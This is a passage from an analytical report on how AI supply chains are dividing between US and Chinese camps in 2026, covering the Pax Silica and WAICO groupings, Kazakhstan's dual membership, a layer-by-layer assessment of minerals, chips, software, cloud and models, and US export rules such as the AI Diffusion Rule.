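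On this view, the US chip controls of 2022 and China's germanium restrictions of 2023 were both coercion, each from a different hub. Huawei's chips are an attempt to exit the US hub. The theory implies that blocs will form in response to coercion or the fear of it, with the states that control hubs at their centre. It also implies that those states will dislike partners with ties to both blocs, because such partners could help a rival get round a choke point.

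The two explanations are partly compatible. Weymouth cites Farrell and Newman's work and describes both US and Chinese policy as "AI mercantilism", which means securing key inputs while keeping them from rivals. The explanations differ on whether governments mainly want to control companies or other states.

For the great powers, the evidence favours Farrell and Newman. The 2022 controls limited Nvidia's sales but were meant to hold back China. In June 2026 Pax Silica's members and other countries signed an AI declaration that favours pro-growth policies over strict regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). Governments trying to regain authority over AI companies would be unlikely to begin with that promise. Weymouth could reply that governments can also gain influence over companies by co-opting them. But Weymouth's theory becomes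 hard to test if both restraining companies and favouring them count as evidence for it.

Weymouth's account works better for states that control no hub and want access to one. The United Arab Emirates (UAE), for instance, accepted US security standards in return for Nvidia chips.

### Four criteria

Two criteria for a bloc, shared control of inputs and exclusion of outsiders, come from its definition. Two more come from the suppliers' problem. Members need obligations, because otherwise any of them can sell to the excluded country. They must also lose something by leaving or breaking ranks, or they will keep their obligations only while it suits them.

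The criteria rule out some organisations with strong legal foundations. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, has a binding treaty and sets technical standards, but almost every state belongs to it, so it is not a bloc.

They also allow for blocs with weak legal foundations, such as CoCom, whose members had no treaty but kept common lists of banned technology and risked US retaliation if they did not comply. The test for Pax Silica is therefore whether governments and companies behave differently because of what they have signed, even if it does not legally bind them.

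### Pax Silica

The US State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure the supply chains for AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026) lists seven countries that signed the founding declaration: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* lists nine founders, adding the Netherlands and the UAE, probably because it includes governments that took part in the first summit without signing.

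Sources also disagree on the later total. Some give 24 and others, including ITIF, give 25. Fifteen countries had signed before a second summit in June 2026, according to Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon*. Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) reports that Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state who created the initiative, announced nine new parties on 25 June. MLex counted ten in the list that the State Department had published by the next day, which probably explains the different totals. The European Commission signed on behalf of the EU, one of the new signatories.

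Signatories of the nonbinding *Pax Silica Declaration* affirm a commitment to shared prosperity, technological progress and economic security, and recognise that they need reliable supply chains. *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that members get access to shared investment opportunities in AI projects in return, and that the United States encourages them to coordinate their export controls.

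Investments under Pax Silica are modest so far. Mother Jones' *Tech Bros and the Trump administration are building an AI empire* (2026) describes a planned US fund of $250 million and a 4,000-acre industrial zone in the Philippines. By comparison, a group of US companies and a Saudi-backed firm announced $80 billion of joint AI projects in 2025. Saudi Arabia has relied on direct agreements with US companies, so a country can evidently get a lot of American technology without Pax Silica.

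A wider group of 35 countries has signed the AI Opportunity Statement, the declaration on pro-growth policies from the June summit. ITIF describes the statement's aims as wider access to AI, more AI development and use, and better digital infrastructure. Signing is largely symbolic. It expresses a shared vision with the United States but does not make a country a member of Pax Silica.

### The San Francisco Declaration

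On 15 November 2026, ten Pax Silica members signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. They were the seven founders plus India, Qatar and the UAE. The full text, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), defines two things that the signatories want to protect together.

The first is sensitive technologies. These include goods, software, materials and knowledge that are essential to AI supply chains and would give "hostile actors" a meaningful military or intelligence advantage, or undue economic leverage, if they acquired them. The second is critical infrastructure, such as ports, communications networks, energy systems and the digital platforms used to run them.

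Shared definitions are useful because governments cannot coordinate controls until they agree on what to control, but these definitions are very broad. CoCom's members had lists that a customs officer could check, while the San Francisco signatories have not yet named any products. They also promise only to cooperate in enforcing their "respective policies", so each government can keep its own rules. They plan working groups, and the State Department has proposed five, on pro-innovation policy, adoption, supply chains, security hubs and AI security.

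The signatories do not even agree on a name for the technology. The main text uses "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term, but according to a footnote some participants call it artificial intelligence.

The declaration does not mention China either, but the Chinese government took it as aimed at China. When asked about it the next day, Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning objected to exclusive groupings and to dividing countries by ideology (Tseng, 2026, *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact*).

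Some of the signatories' language fits Weymouth's theory. Erez Askal, who heads Israel's National AI Directorate, described the aim as "Collaborative Sovereignty", in which countries protect their technology together and depend less on outside suppliers, according to Israel National News' *Israel signs landmark US-led agreement to protect critical AI technologies*. But the declaration treats hostile actors as the threat, and nothing in it would restrain Nvidia or OpenAI. Its signatories also want to protect private investment.

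### WAICO

China proposed WAICO in July 2025. Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). The signatories included Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Laos and Kazakhstan. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing.

Eight more countries, including Vietnam, Iran, Tanzania and Georgia, signed on 30 and 31 July, according to CCTV News' *又有多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026). By 12 August China's foreign minister was citing 38 founding states. The Chinese government counts the later signatories as founders, so 29 and 38 are both official figures for different dates.

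Anna Sytnik analyses the agreement in *Интеллектуальное большинство*, an article for the Russian newspaper Kommersant. Any state may join, and each member has one vote on the organisation's council. The council tries to decide by consensus and, if that fails, needs a two-thirds majority. If all 38 signatories become members, that majority will be 26 votes, so China would need 25 other members to vote with it.

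China has other sources of influence. WAICO's headquarters is in Shanghai, and the Chinese government is the treaty's depositary, so it keeps the official text and receives members' notices of ratification. WAICO can take voluntary contributions from states, companies and individuals as well as annual membership fees. Sytnik points out that the agreement sets no limit on any one donor's share and requires no public register of donations. It also provides for no permanent body of independent technical experts, although WAICO intends to help coordinate AI standards. A rich member could therefore shape the organisation's work without winning many votes.

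WAICO's members are supposed to benefit mainly from training, joint projects and a say in standards. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) lists its main functions as harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source AI. To support this agenda, China has promised developing countries 5,000 places on educational programmes and is giving a weather-warning system to 30 countries. It made those offers to developing countries in general, so a government may not need to join WAICO to benefit.

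Unlike Pax Silica's declaration, the WAICO agreement is a treaty, and states that ratify it take on legal obligations, though light ones. The organisation deals only with civilian AI, and members settle disputes by consultation, with no compulsory arbitration.

China's legislature approved the treaty on 6 November 2026, as Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reports. Three days later, a Foreign Ministry spokesman said that China was the first country to ratify it and was still working to get the organisation running, according to Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026). Russia's government accepted the treaty later that month. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026) gives 26 November as the date the treaty takes effect, but Russia's acceptance took effect the same day, so the date may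 apply only to Russia.

Members have already held their first summit, in Beijing. An Iranian official there called for fair and affordable access to computing power and AI models, and criticised technological restrictions and "unilateral coercive measures", according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*. Farrell and Newman's theory would lead us to expect this from a country under US sanctions. But WAICO does not yet give Iran much of a way around those restrictions, because membership does not entitle it to chips.

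### The draft US letter

On 14 August 2026 Reuters reported that the State Department had drafted a letter telling partner countries to choose between the American and Chinese initiatives. Countries that also joined China's framework would risk exclusion from Pax Silica. The draft states that "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing" and describes signing the Pax Silica Declaration as a commitment, more than a "membership subscription". Like the San Francisco Declaration, the draft does not name China.

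The letter was meant for all 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement. By ITIF's count, at least ten of them had never signed the Pax Silica Declaration, so they would have been asked for loyalty in return for benefits they did not have.

*The US is about to make its allies pick a side* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a US official told Reuters a country can hardly be a credible partner in one technology ecosystem while signing up to a Chinese initiative with a competing vision. The worry is reasonable if WAICO's standards lead members to buy Chinese networks and data centres, through which sensitive technology might leak. But members don't have to buy Chinese equipment and non-members can, so a rule about the equipment would address the leak more directly than a rule about membership.

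It is unclear whether Washington ever sent the letter. The draft was undated, Reuters could not establish when it would go out or whether the wording would change, and the State Department declined to comment on leaked documents. Sytnik, writing in September, still called it a draft and noted that it set out no procedure for expelling anyone.

### Kazakhstan's double membership

In June 2026 Kazakhstan became the first Central Asian country to join Pax Silica. On 16 July its minister for AI, Zhaslan Madiyev, signed the WAICO agreement in Shanghai. The next day President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev praised China's leadership and said WAICO could become a leading institution in global AI, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Kazakhstan was the only country known to have joined both when Reuters reported on the draft letter, and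 its decision had caused alarm in Washington.

Kazakhstan broke no rule. The WAICO agreement allows members to join other groups, and the American ban exists only in the draft. Its choice also made sense. Suppose Pax Silica is worth *a* to a country and WAICO is worth *w*, and the country thinks there is a probability *p* that the United States will expel it for joining both. If it stays in Pax Silica alone, it gets *a*. If it joins both, it can expect (1 − *p*)*a* + *w*. Joining both is better when

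*w* > *pa*

If Pax Silica is worth 100 to the country and WAICO is worth 20, it should join both as long as it puts the risk of expulsion from Pax Silica below 20 percent. In July 2026 that risk must have looked small. The leak of the letter raised the risk for every other country considering joining both, even if the State Department never sent anything.

Expulsion would also hurt the United States. Kazakhstan has large reserves of minerals that advanced chips require, and Pax Silica exists partly to reduce dependence on Chinese minerals. Expelling a supplier would work against that aim, which makes the threat less believable. The United States could pressure Kazakhstan in other ways, such as by delaying chip licences, but the calculation leaves out the effects of such measures.

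Kazakhstan did not sign the San Francisco Declaration in November, but this is weak evidence that it was punished. Of the 25 parties that had joined Pax Silica by August, 15 did not sign, including the EU. Kazakhstan can also step back quietly by not ratifying the treaty it signed, since a state does not become a full party until it ratifies. If it ratifies and keeps its place in Pax Silica, that will be good evidence that the American group does not demand exclusive loyalty.

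Other governments are watching. Singapore, a founder of Pax Silica, was still considering an invitation to join WAICO in September.

### How far each body is a bloc

The table applies the four criteria, with CoCom for comparison.

| Criterion | CoCom | Pax Silica | WAICO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared control of inputs | Yes, through agreed lists | Members control many inputs, but separately | No |
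| Exclusion of outsiders | Yes | Partly | No |
| Obligations | Informal but real | Very few | Legal but light |
| Cost of leaving or breaking ranks | Some, mainly US retaliation | Untested | Low |

Pax Silica is strongest on inputs. Its members are home to the leading chip designers and the leading makers of memory and lithography machines. Two Japanese companies, Shin-Etsu Chemical and SUMCO, produce about half of the silicon wafers used in advanced electronics, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Dissecting the “Pax” in Pax Silica and Manila’s Opportunity*. It has two large gaps. Taiwan, home of TSMC, had only guest status at the founding, and China does about 80 percent of the world's rare-earth refining.

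But members that each hold some of the inputs do not necessarily control them together. Some observers in India called Pax Silica a "club" whose members could enforce choke points in the chip supply chain, according to a Carnegie Endowment (2026) analysis, but so far it has no common list of controlled goods. When the Dutch government decides whether ASML may sell a machine to China, it follows Dutch law and faces pressure from Washington, both of which existed before Pax Silica.

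US officials have sent mixed signals about whether Pax Silica is meant to exclude other countries. The State Department said at the launch that the partnership was "not about isolating others", according to The Tribune's *US forms Pax Silica with allies*. That same month, Helberg told reporters the goal was a competitive edge no adversary could overcome. Members reserve some investment opportunities for themselves but can still trade with China, except where their own export laws forbid it. The most important exclusion comes from those laws. US chip rules apply to companies in Japan, Kazakhstan and Saudi Arabia, regardless of what their governments have signed.

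A member that left Pax Silica today would formally lose little. But it might fear that the United States would treat it less generously over chips, and that fear could deter members from leaving or defying Washington, even without a written rule. Nobody will know whether the fear is justified until a member does one or the other.

Pax Silica is therefore best described as the beginnings of a bloc. It would become a full one if its members agreed on a common list of technologies to withhold from the same buyers, and if any member that broke the agreement faced noticeable consequences. The working group on supply chains could draft such a list. The EU and the other members that stayed out of the San Francisco Declaration would then have to decide whether to follow it.

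WAICO is not a bloc by these criteria, and in some respects it is designed not to be one. It is open to the United States and its allies, though no G7 or EU country has joined. Its support for open-source AI makes technology available to outsiders as well as members. China controls important minerals and models, but its government decides on export licences without consulting WAICO.

China's closest partners are also divided over WAICO. Seven of the eleven members of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, have signed the WAICO agreement. India and the UAE joined Pax Silica instead, while Egypt and Saudi Arabia have joined neither. At their September summit, the BRICS leaders welcomed the Shanghai AI conference but did not mention WAICO.

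WAICO could still contribute to a division through its work on standards. Weymouth treats the EU as the centre of a different kind of bloc, one that relies on rules and access to a large market because it has few leading AI companies. If most WAICO members required AI products to meet standards that only Chinese suppliers could easily satisfy, American companies would be at a disadvantage in those markets, even though the United States was free to join WAICO. If WAICO instead adopted standards that companies on both sides already use, Chinese and American systems could become easier to combine.

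## How far the AI stack has split, layer by layer

Neither Pax Silica nor WAICO obliges a company to buy everything from one side, so how divided AI is in practice depends on whether buyers can still combine American and Chinese technology. Some layers of the AI stack have two separate supply lines, and others have only one. The layers also differ in the cost of switching and in how fast the two sides are separating.

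### Market share and the charge of hubris

In its August 2026 study, Rhodium Group converted market shares in each layer into scores from 0 to 4. It compared China with the United States and with a group of US partners: the rest of the G7, the whole EU, South Korea, Taiwan, Norway, Australia, Mexico and Israel.

| Layer | United States | US partners | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical raw materials | 0.1 | 0.2 | 3.0 |
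| Energy | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Semiconductors | 0.7 | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Cloud infrastructure | 3.1 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| AI models | 2.5 | 0.2 | 2.7 |
| Telecoms networks | 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Connected devices | 0.1 | 1.1 | 2.6 |
| Applications and services | 2.9 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Rhodium Group gives the United States the highest score in only two of the eight layers. In semiconductors, the United States barely beats China, and its partners hold most of the strength. Rhodium Group uses the scores to criticize what it calls hubris in Washington. It argues that many US policymakers look only at chips, cloud and frontier models, where the United States is strong, and believe they can lock in that lead. It says they also assume that other governments will readily give up sovereignty for access to US-controlled technology. It concludes that only China has a credible path to supplying the whole stack by itself,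 and that the United States can match China's scale only by pooling production and demand with its partners.

The point about partners is sound, but some scores need careful interpretation. The semiconductor score averages machines, materials and manufacturing but leaves out chip design, which Nvidia dominates. China scores higher than the United States on models, although Rhodium Group itself notes that American developers have built every model that has advanced the frontier since 2023. China also has a long way to go to reach self-sufficiency, as its chip output shows.

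A market can also be concentrated without being split between blocs. If one country refines nearly all of a metal and sells it to everyone, both blocs still share that market.

### Minerals

China is the only large source of refined minerals for most buyers, and supply has become more concentrated there even as other governments tried to reduce their dependence. Since 2020 China has provided about 90 percent of the growth in world supply of cobalt, graphite and rare earths, according to Rhodium Group. Chinese factories also consume more than half the world's copper, lithium, nickel and several other metals, so investors have good reason to build new refineries there.

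Switching away from Chinese suppliers is slow and expensive. A new rare-earth mine outside China takes about eight years on average. Rhodium Group cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that replacing all the Chinese components in the second version of Tesla's Optimus robot would raise its cost from $46,000 to $131,000.

Some minerals have a second supply line, but it is limited. A small network in the United States, Canada and Belgium produces germanium, for example, and Rhodium Group thinks orders from data centre builders could pay for the network to expand. Until such projects grow, the two sides will remain dependent on each other at this layer, and China will have most of the leverage.

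### Chipmaking machines

Foreign companies still supply about three quarters of the chipmaking equipment that China buys, but their position is weakening. Rhodium Group found that the five leading foreign suppliers' sales in China fell by about 3 percent a year over the seven quarters from the second quarter of 2024, while those of the five leading Chinese suppliers grew by 36 percent a year. If the whole market followed those two trends, Chinese suppliers would hold half of it in a little over three years.

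Lithography makes that extrapolation too optimistic. Chinese companies such as Naura compete well in most other kinds of chipmaking machine, including those that etch circuits and deposit thin layers of material. YMTC, a Chinese maker of storage chips, reportedly gets more than half its tools from local suppliers, but its chips depend far less on advanced lithography than AI processors do. Epoch AI expects China's own advanced lithography machines to arrive only after 2030.

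A Chinese factory can therefore replace many of its foreign machines but not the most important ones. It also relies on foreign companies to service the machines it already has.

### Chips and memory

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. The gap in computing power is much wider, because the average Nvidia chip is nearly seven times as powerful as Huawei's. Measured in equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia chip that first shipped in 2022, Huawei's output comes to 880,000 and Nvidia's to 23 million. Huawei's total is less than 4 percent of Nvidia's, or 6 percent at the high end of Epoch AI's range.

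Huawei's supply line is also less Chinese than it looks. Epoch AI divides the 1.5 million chips by the memory they contain:

- 750,000 use a slower kind of memory, which a Chinese company could supply.
- 430,000 use foreign fast memory that Huawei stockpiled or that smugglers brought in during 2025.
- 240,000 use Chinese fast memory.
- 80,000 use other smuggled fast memory.

About a third of Huawei's chips depend on foreign memory. The company's leading chip in 2025 also contained processors that TSMC had made in Taiwan.

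Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. If Huawei then used only Chinese fast memory, its output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Rhodium Group also sees memory as the limit. It calculates that in 2027 China could make enough processors for between 1.2 million and more than 6 million Huawei chips, but doubts that Chinese companies can supply enough memory for them. In an optimistic case, China's production capacity for fast memory grows 18-fold between the end of 2026 and the end of 2030. Huawei would then produce 12 to 18 percent as much computing power as Epoch AI expects from Nvidia in 2028, and Nvidia's output will presumably have grown further by 2030.

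In China, however, the two companies are close rivals. Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI chips there in the first half of 2026, 44 percent fewer than a year earlier, and had 34 percent of the market. Huawei shipped 572,000 and had 28 percent, and four other Chinese makers together had 19 percent. The Standard's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds* (2026) takes these figures from the market researcher IDC. They are counts of chips, so they don't measure each company's share of computing power. Huawei's Eric Xu has said that its Ascend chips already outsell Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei*. IDC's count does not support that for the first half of the year, though Huawei may have moved ahead since.

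Outside China, there is hardly any alternative to American AI chips. Xu acknowledged that Huawei cannot meet demand even at home and supplies only a few foreign customers. Rhodium Group reports that Huawei's reported attempts to sell small quantities in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Malaysia had little success under the threat of a US backlash. A government elsewhere that wants tens of thousands of AI chips has to wait unless Washington allows it to buy American ones.

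For buyers who can get both, how much performance per dollar they lose by switching from Nvidia to Huawei depends on what they use the chips for. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei's Ascend 950DT costs about $20,000 and Nvidia's B300 about $40,000. At those prices, the Nvidia chip does 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar, but the two move data to and from memory at the same rate per dollar. Running a finished model often depends more on memory than on arithmetic, so judging by its specifications, the Huawei chip can be good value for that use. In practice, Nvidia's better software gives its chip a further advantage.

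### The software that ties models to chips

The consultancy BCG (2026) sees CANN, Huawei's alternative to Nvidia's CUDA, as part of a "great bifurcation" of AI into two increasingly incompatible stacks, because most AI code now in commercial use would need rewriting to run on CANN. Bruegel, a think tank in Brussels, points out that most developers write in PyTorch, a general programming toolkit, and seldom write CUDA directly. This makes switching easier, because a Huawei plug-in lets standard PyTorch code run on its Ascend chips.

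The two accounts are compatible if they describe different kinds of code. A researcher's ordinary PyTorch program may need few changes. A company that serves a model to millions of people usually adds routines tuned to one kind of chip, which its engineers would have to rewrite for another. Even code that runs on the new chip may run slowly. Epoch AI notes that the choice of software for serving a model can change performance more than tenfold on identical hardware.

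Training a model is harder to move off Nvidia chips than running one. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even after Huawei sent engineers to help, and went back to Nvidia, according to Epoch AI.

More developers now use CANN, which widens the split in one sense. But Huawei wins customers by making CANN more like CUDA. Wccftech reports that a major upgrade added several features from CUDA's programming model, and that this is partly why Chinese technology companies plan to use the new chips more widely. DeepSeek has also released tools that help other developers use Ascend. China is gaining a second software system, but moving between the two is probably getting easier.

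### Cloud and data centres

Foreign cloud providers have a negligible share of the market in both the United States and China, according to BCG. China now requires state-funded data centres to use only domestic chips.

The American side is growing much faster. According to Rhodium Group, US companies spent five times as much as Chinese ones on data centres in 2022 and 2023, and ten times as much in 2025. BCG puts total capital spending by large technology companies in 2025 at over $400 billion for US companies and $63 billion for Chinese ones, a ratio of about six to one. The gap in total data centre capacity is much smaller, with more than 50 gigawatts in the United States and 31 in China, but much of that capacity is used for ordinary computing. BCG cites an estimate that the United States has eight times as much computing power suited to AI as China.

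In other countries the separation is incomplete. Alibaba and ByteDance are investing heavily in AI capacity abroad, and Chinese labs have rented US-designed chips in other Asian countries, although tighter US rules now threaten that access. A customer in Brazil or Indonesia can in principle use an American cloud for one task and a Chinese cloud for another, and can move work between them if its software does not depend on features that only one provider offers.

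### Models

Closed models have split by country. BCG reports that frontier systems from the United States or China are either unavailable to customers in the other country or under growing political scrutiny there. Apple therefore uses Alibaba for its AI features in China and OpenAI elsewhere. The US order that led Anthropic to shut off Fable 5 went further by barring all foreigners, including those living in the United States.

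Open-weight models still circulate freely, and users can switch between them easily. Rhodium Group points out that replacing a model provider is far easier than replacing hardware, and that many companies already run several models side by side. Price gives them a reason to include Chinese models. In May 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 cost $1.71 per million tokens, compared with $11.25 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to BCG.

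This openness depends on Chinese developers continuing to publish their models. Giving them away brings in little revenue, and some developers now require large commercial users to negotiate a separate licence. Beijing may also become less keen on open release as models gain dangerous abilities.

### Technical standards

The telecoms market has split much further by supplier than by technical standard. Beijing reportedly told Chinese network operators to reserve at least 70 percent of their 4G equipment purchases for Huawei and ZTE, and more than 90 percent for 5G, while many Western governments have kept the two companies out of their networks. Yet both sides build to a common 5G standard, so the same phone can work on either side's equipment. Outside China and the G7, Huawei and ZTE have made about half of all 5G radio equipment sales since 2018.

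The next generation, 6G, could be less uniform, because countries disagree about whether to use the upper 6 GHz band for mobile networks or Wi-Fi. Their choices do not follow the split between Pax Silica and WAICO. India and several EU countries, all on the American side through Pax Silica, lean towards mobile networks, which China has chosen. South Korea, another member, has followed the United States in choosing Wi-Fi, and so has Saudi Arabia, which belongs to neither group. Governments seem to be choosing the use that suits their own industries, and a chip maker can often support both.

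### The claim of an asymmetric split

A commentary in the business publication Caixin Global argues that AI hardware is splitting but AI models will stay connected. Officials can stop chips at a border, but a government would have to police every developer and company to ban the use of open weights. Distillation is also hard to stop because it leaves almost no trace.

AI would divide from the bottom up, starting with hardware, which is the reverse of what happened to the internet. China's Great Firewall and various national rules divided what users can reach, but the underlying network stayed whole because a network is worth more the further it extends. According to the commentary, a split in AI would be the worst of both worlds, because everyone would pay for duplicate hardware while capabilities still spread between the blocs.

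The American and Chinese stacks still overlap in DeepSeek V4. DeepSeek trained the Chinese model at least partly on chips that Nvidia designed, according to BCG, and Nvidia supported it on its Blackwell chips from the day of release, according to Wccftech. A German insurer could download the weights and serve the model to its staff from Nvidia chips in Frankfurt, and neither the American nor the Chinese government would be able to withdraw that copy.

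The claim passes that test, but hardware still matters. If the United States cuts DeepSeek off from Nvidia chips, the insurer may have to wait longer for a better successor to V4.

Chinese models have also found users in the United States. Coinbase, a US cryptocurrency exchange, routes its engineers' requests by default to cheaper Chinese open-weight models such as GLM-5.2 and Kimi 2.7. It also uses frontier models for planning and cheaper ones for carrying out the plans. Rhodium Group reports that these and other measures nearly halved Coinbase's AI spending while its use grew rapidly, so the Chinese models account for only part of the saving. This hardly ties Coinbase to a Chinese stack, because it could quickly switch the same requests to another model.

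However, the US government could discourage the use of Chinese models without policing every developer. Rhodium Group suggests that it could sanction Chinese labs or put them on restricted lists, which would raise the legal and reputational risk for their customers. A listed company with lawyers and auditors would probably then stop using the models, though a hobbyist would not. Commercial use of models is therefore easier to split between blocs than the claim implies.

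The last test is whether Chinese models are tuned for Chinese chips, and V4 is again the best example. Huawei said its whole range of large Ascend systems was "fully adapted" to V4, according to the South China Morning Post. The adaptation was for running the model, and leading Chinese models still relied on advanced US chips. V4 also ran on Blackwell chips from the first day, so tuning it for Huawei's chips did not prevent its use on other companies' chips.

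BCG expects each side to increasingly tune its models for its own hardware, which would gradually make it harder to switch to the other side's, even if no law forbade it. That is plausible for models that serve only Chinese customers. But Huawei has so few chips to export that a Chinese developer that wants users abroad has a strong reason to keep its models compatible with Nvidia's hardware.

Hardware is easier to divide between blocs than models are, but there are exceptions on both sides. Controls haven't kept all restricted hardware out of China. Before US controls on fast memory took effect in December 2024, Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million units, which Epoch AI estimates is enough for 1 to 2 million Ascend chips, and smugglers have brought in more since. Closed models can be divided almost as firmly as chips, because the provider can refuse customers. Nobody has managed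 to divide open weights, but this shared layer could shrink if Chinese developers stopped publishing their best work.

### The claim of three incompatible systems

*The AI Triad* (Lin, Hua and Ying, 2026) goes further than BCG and describes three diverging systems, led by the United States, China and the EU. It argues that US policies favour fast innovation, Chinese policies favour wide deployment, and European policies favour governance and safeguards. These choices become hard to reverse, since a chip factory takes three to five years to build and a research culture takes decades.

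Researchers at South China Normal University compared policy documents with test scores for 13 AI models, data on chip supply, patents and the records of nearly 500,000 research papers, according to ScienceBlog's *Three AI Superpowers Are Developing Incompatible Technologies That May Never Converge*. This evidence can show that the regions have different priorities and strengths, but not that their systems are incompatible. Testing that would require moving a model or an application from one region's technology to another's and measuring the time, cost and loss of performance.

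Test scores suggest that models from the United States, China and Europe are good substitutes for one another. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 95 out of 100, Anthropic's Claude 3 scored 94, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 scored 90 and Mistral Large 2, from France, scored 89. All four models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence of the current gap.

Europe also lacks a separate supply chain. Rhodium Group gives America's partners, including the whole EU, a score of 0.0 for cloud and 0.2 for models. ASML's lithography machines, Europe's great strength, are part of the supply chain behind Nvidia's chips.

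The study is more convincing about rules. A company that operates in all three regions faces different requirements on data, transparency and safety, and may have to maintain parallel systems to meet them. This is fragmentation and can be expensive, but the company could often run the same model in all three regions and change how it stores data or documents its tests. The study also implies that full incompatibility has not happened yet, since its scenarios treat it as one possible outcome over the next five years, alongside managed competition and cooperation forced by a crisis.

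### Degree of separation by layer

The table compares Chinese supply with supply from the United States and its partners, as of late 2026. The last column is a judgement.

| Layer | Do two supply lines exist? | Can users switch? | Is separation growing? | Degree of separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minerals | Barely, since China does most refining | Slowly and at high cost | Little so far | Low |
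| Chipmaking machines | Yes, except for advanced lithography | For many machines | Yes | Medium |
| AI chips and memory | In China, partly; elsewhere, hardly | Yes, usually with a loss of performance | Yes, fast in China | High in China, low elsewhere |
| Software for chips | Yes | Fairly easily for ordinary code, with difficulty for training | In use, yes; in design, probably not | Medium |
| Cloud and data centres | Yes | Mostly in third countries | Yes | High in the US and China, medium elsewhere |
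| Closed models | Yes | Easily in many third countries, seldom in the US or China | Yes | High between the US and China |
| Open-weight models | Two groups of developers, one shared pool | Easily | Not yet | Low |
| Technical standards | Mostly shared | Often, since equipment can support both | Possibly, with 6G | Low |

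## Restricting access to chips, computing power and models

Government restrictions account for much of the separation in chips, cloud computing and closed models. Between January 2025 and November 2026, the United States issued rules or orders on all three. It never enforced its worldwide rule on chips. It then loosened its policy on selling older chips to China, but the Chinese government kept most of them out. An order on two closed models lasted less than a month. A rule on rented computing power took effect on 19 November 2026, too recently to judge its results.

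### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule a week before it left office. Companies would have needed a licence, or an exception, to send advanced AI chips to any country. The terms depended on which of three groups the country belonged to.

| Group | Members | Terms for advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| Allies | 18, including Britain, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan | No limit on quantity |
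| Middle tier | All other countries, including India, Israel, Poland and the United Arab Emirates | A cap for each country, with exceptions for small orders and trusted operators |
| Restricted | 23 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, plus Macau | Presumption of denial |

A Chinese company could not avoid the rule by opening a branch in Germany, because the restrictions depended on where the buyer and its ultimate parent were headquartered.

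The default cap for each middle-tier country was 790 million TPP, according to Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025). TPP is a chip's top speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. Nvidia's H100 can do about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800, so the cap equalled about 50,000 H100s. A country that gave Washington satisfactory security commitments could get up to twice that amount. Because the cap limited total computing power, it would have allowed fewer chips of a faster model, such as about 14,600 of Nvidia's B300.

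Orders totalling up to 26.9 million TPP per customer per year, or about 1,700 H100s, needed no licence, according to Mondaq. A Polish company that wanted 20,000 H100s for a new data centre would have needed one. Its order would have used 40 percent of Poland's default allocation, so the cap would have allowed at most two such orders.

The company could have avoided this competition by becoming a trusted data-centre operator, which the rule called a validated end user. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) calculates that a middle-tier company with this status could have obtained computing power equal to over 300,000 H100s, more than six times the limit for its entire country. To qualify, it would have had to meet security and reporting conditions and reassess its business with embargoed countries. The law firm compares the whole system to Allied rationing in the First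 World War.

A separate status allowed American and allied companies to build data centres in most of the world under one authorisation. They had to keep at least 75 percent of their advanced chips in the United States and allied countries, and could put no more than 7 percent in any one country elsewhere. An operator with a million H100s could have placed at most 250,000 outside these countries, with no more than 70,000 of them in India, for example.

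The rule restricted exports of the weights of the largest closed models. Wiley Rein explains that officials would, by default, have denied applications to export them outside the allied group. The restriction also applied to some models trained abroad on US-controlled chips. It did not cover open weights, so a buyer that could not get a closed model's weights could still download an open model a few months behind it.

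In May 2025 the Trump administration decided not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, after protests from industry and from US partners and allies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Older licence requirements for China and most of the Middle East stayed in place. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) describes guidance that the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued at the same time. BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere might break US rules, and told exporters to treat a data centre's training of models for Chinese companies as a warning sign.

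BIS did not formally remove the rule until November 2026. No country reached its cap, so there is no evidence on whether the caps would have slowed the spread of AI or merely sent buyers elsewhere.

### Sales of H200 chips to China

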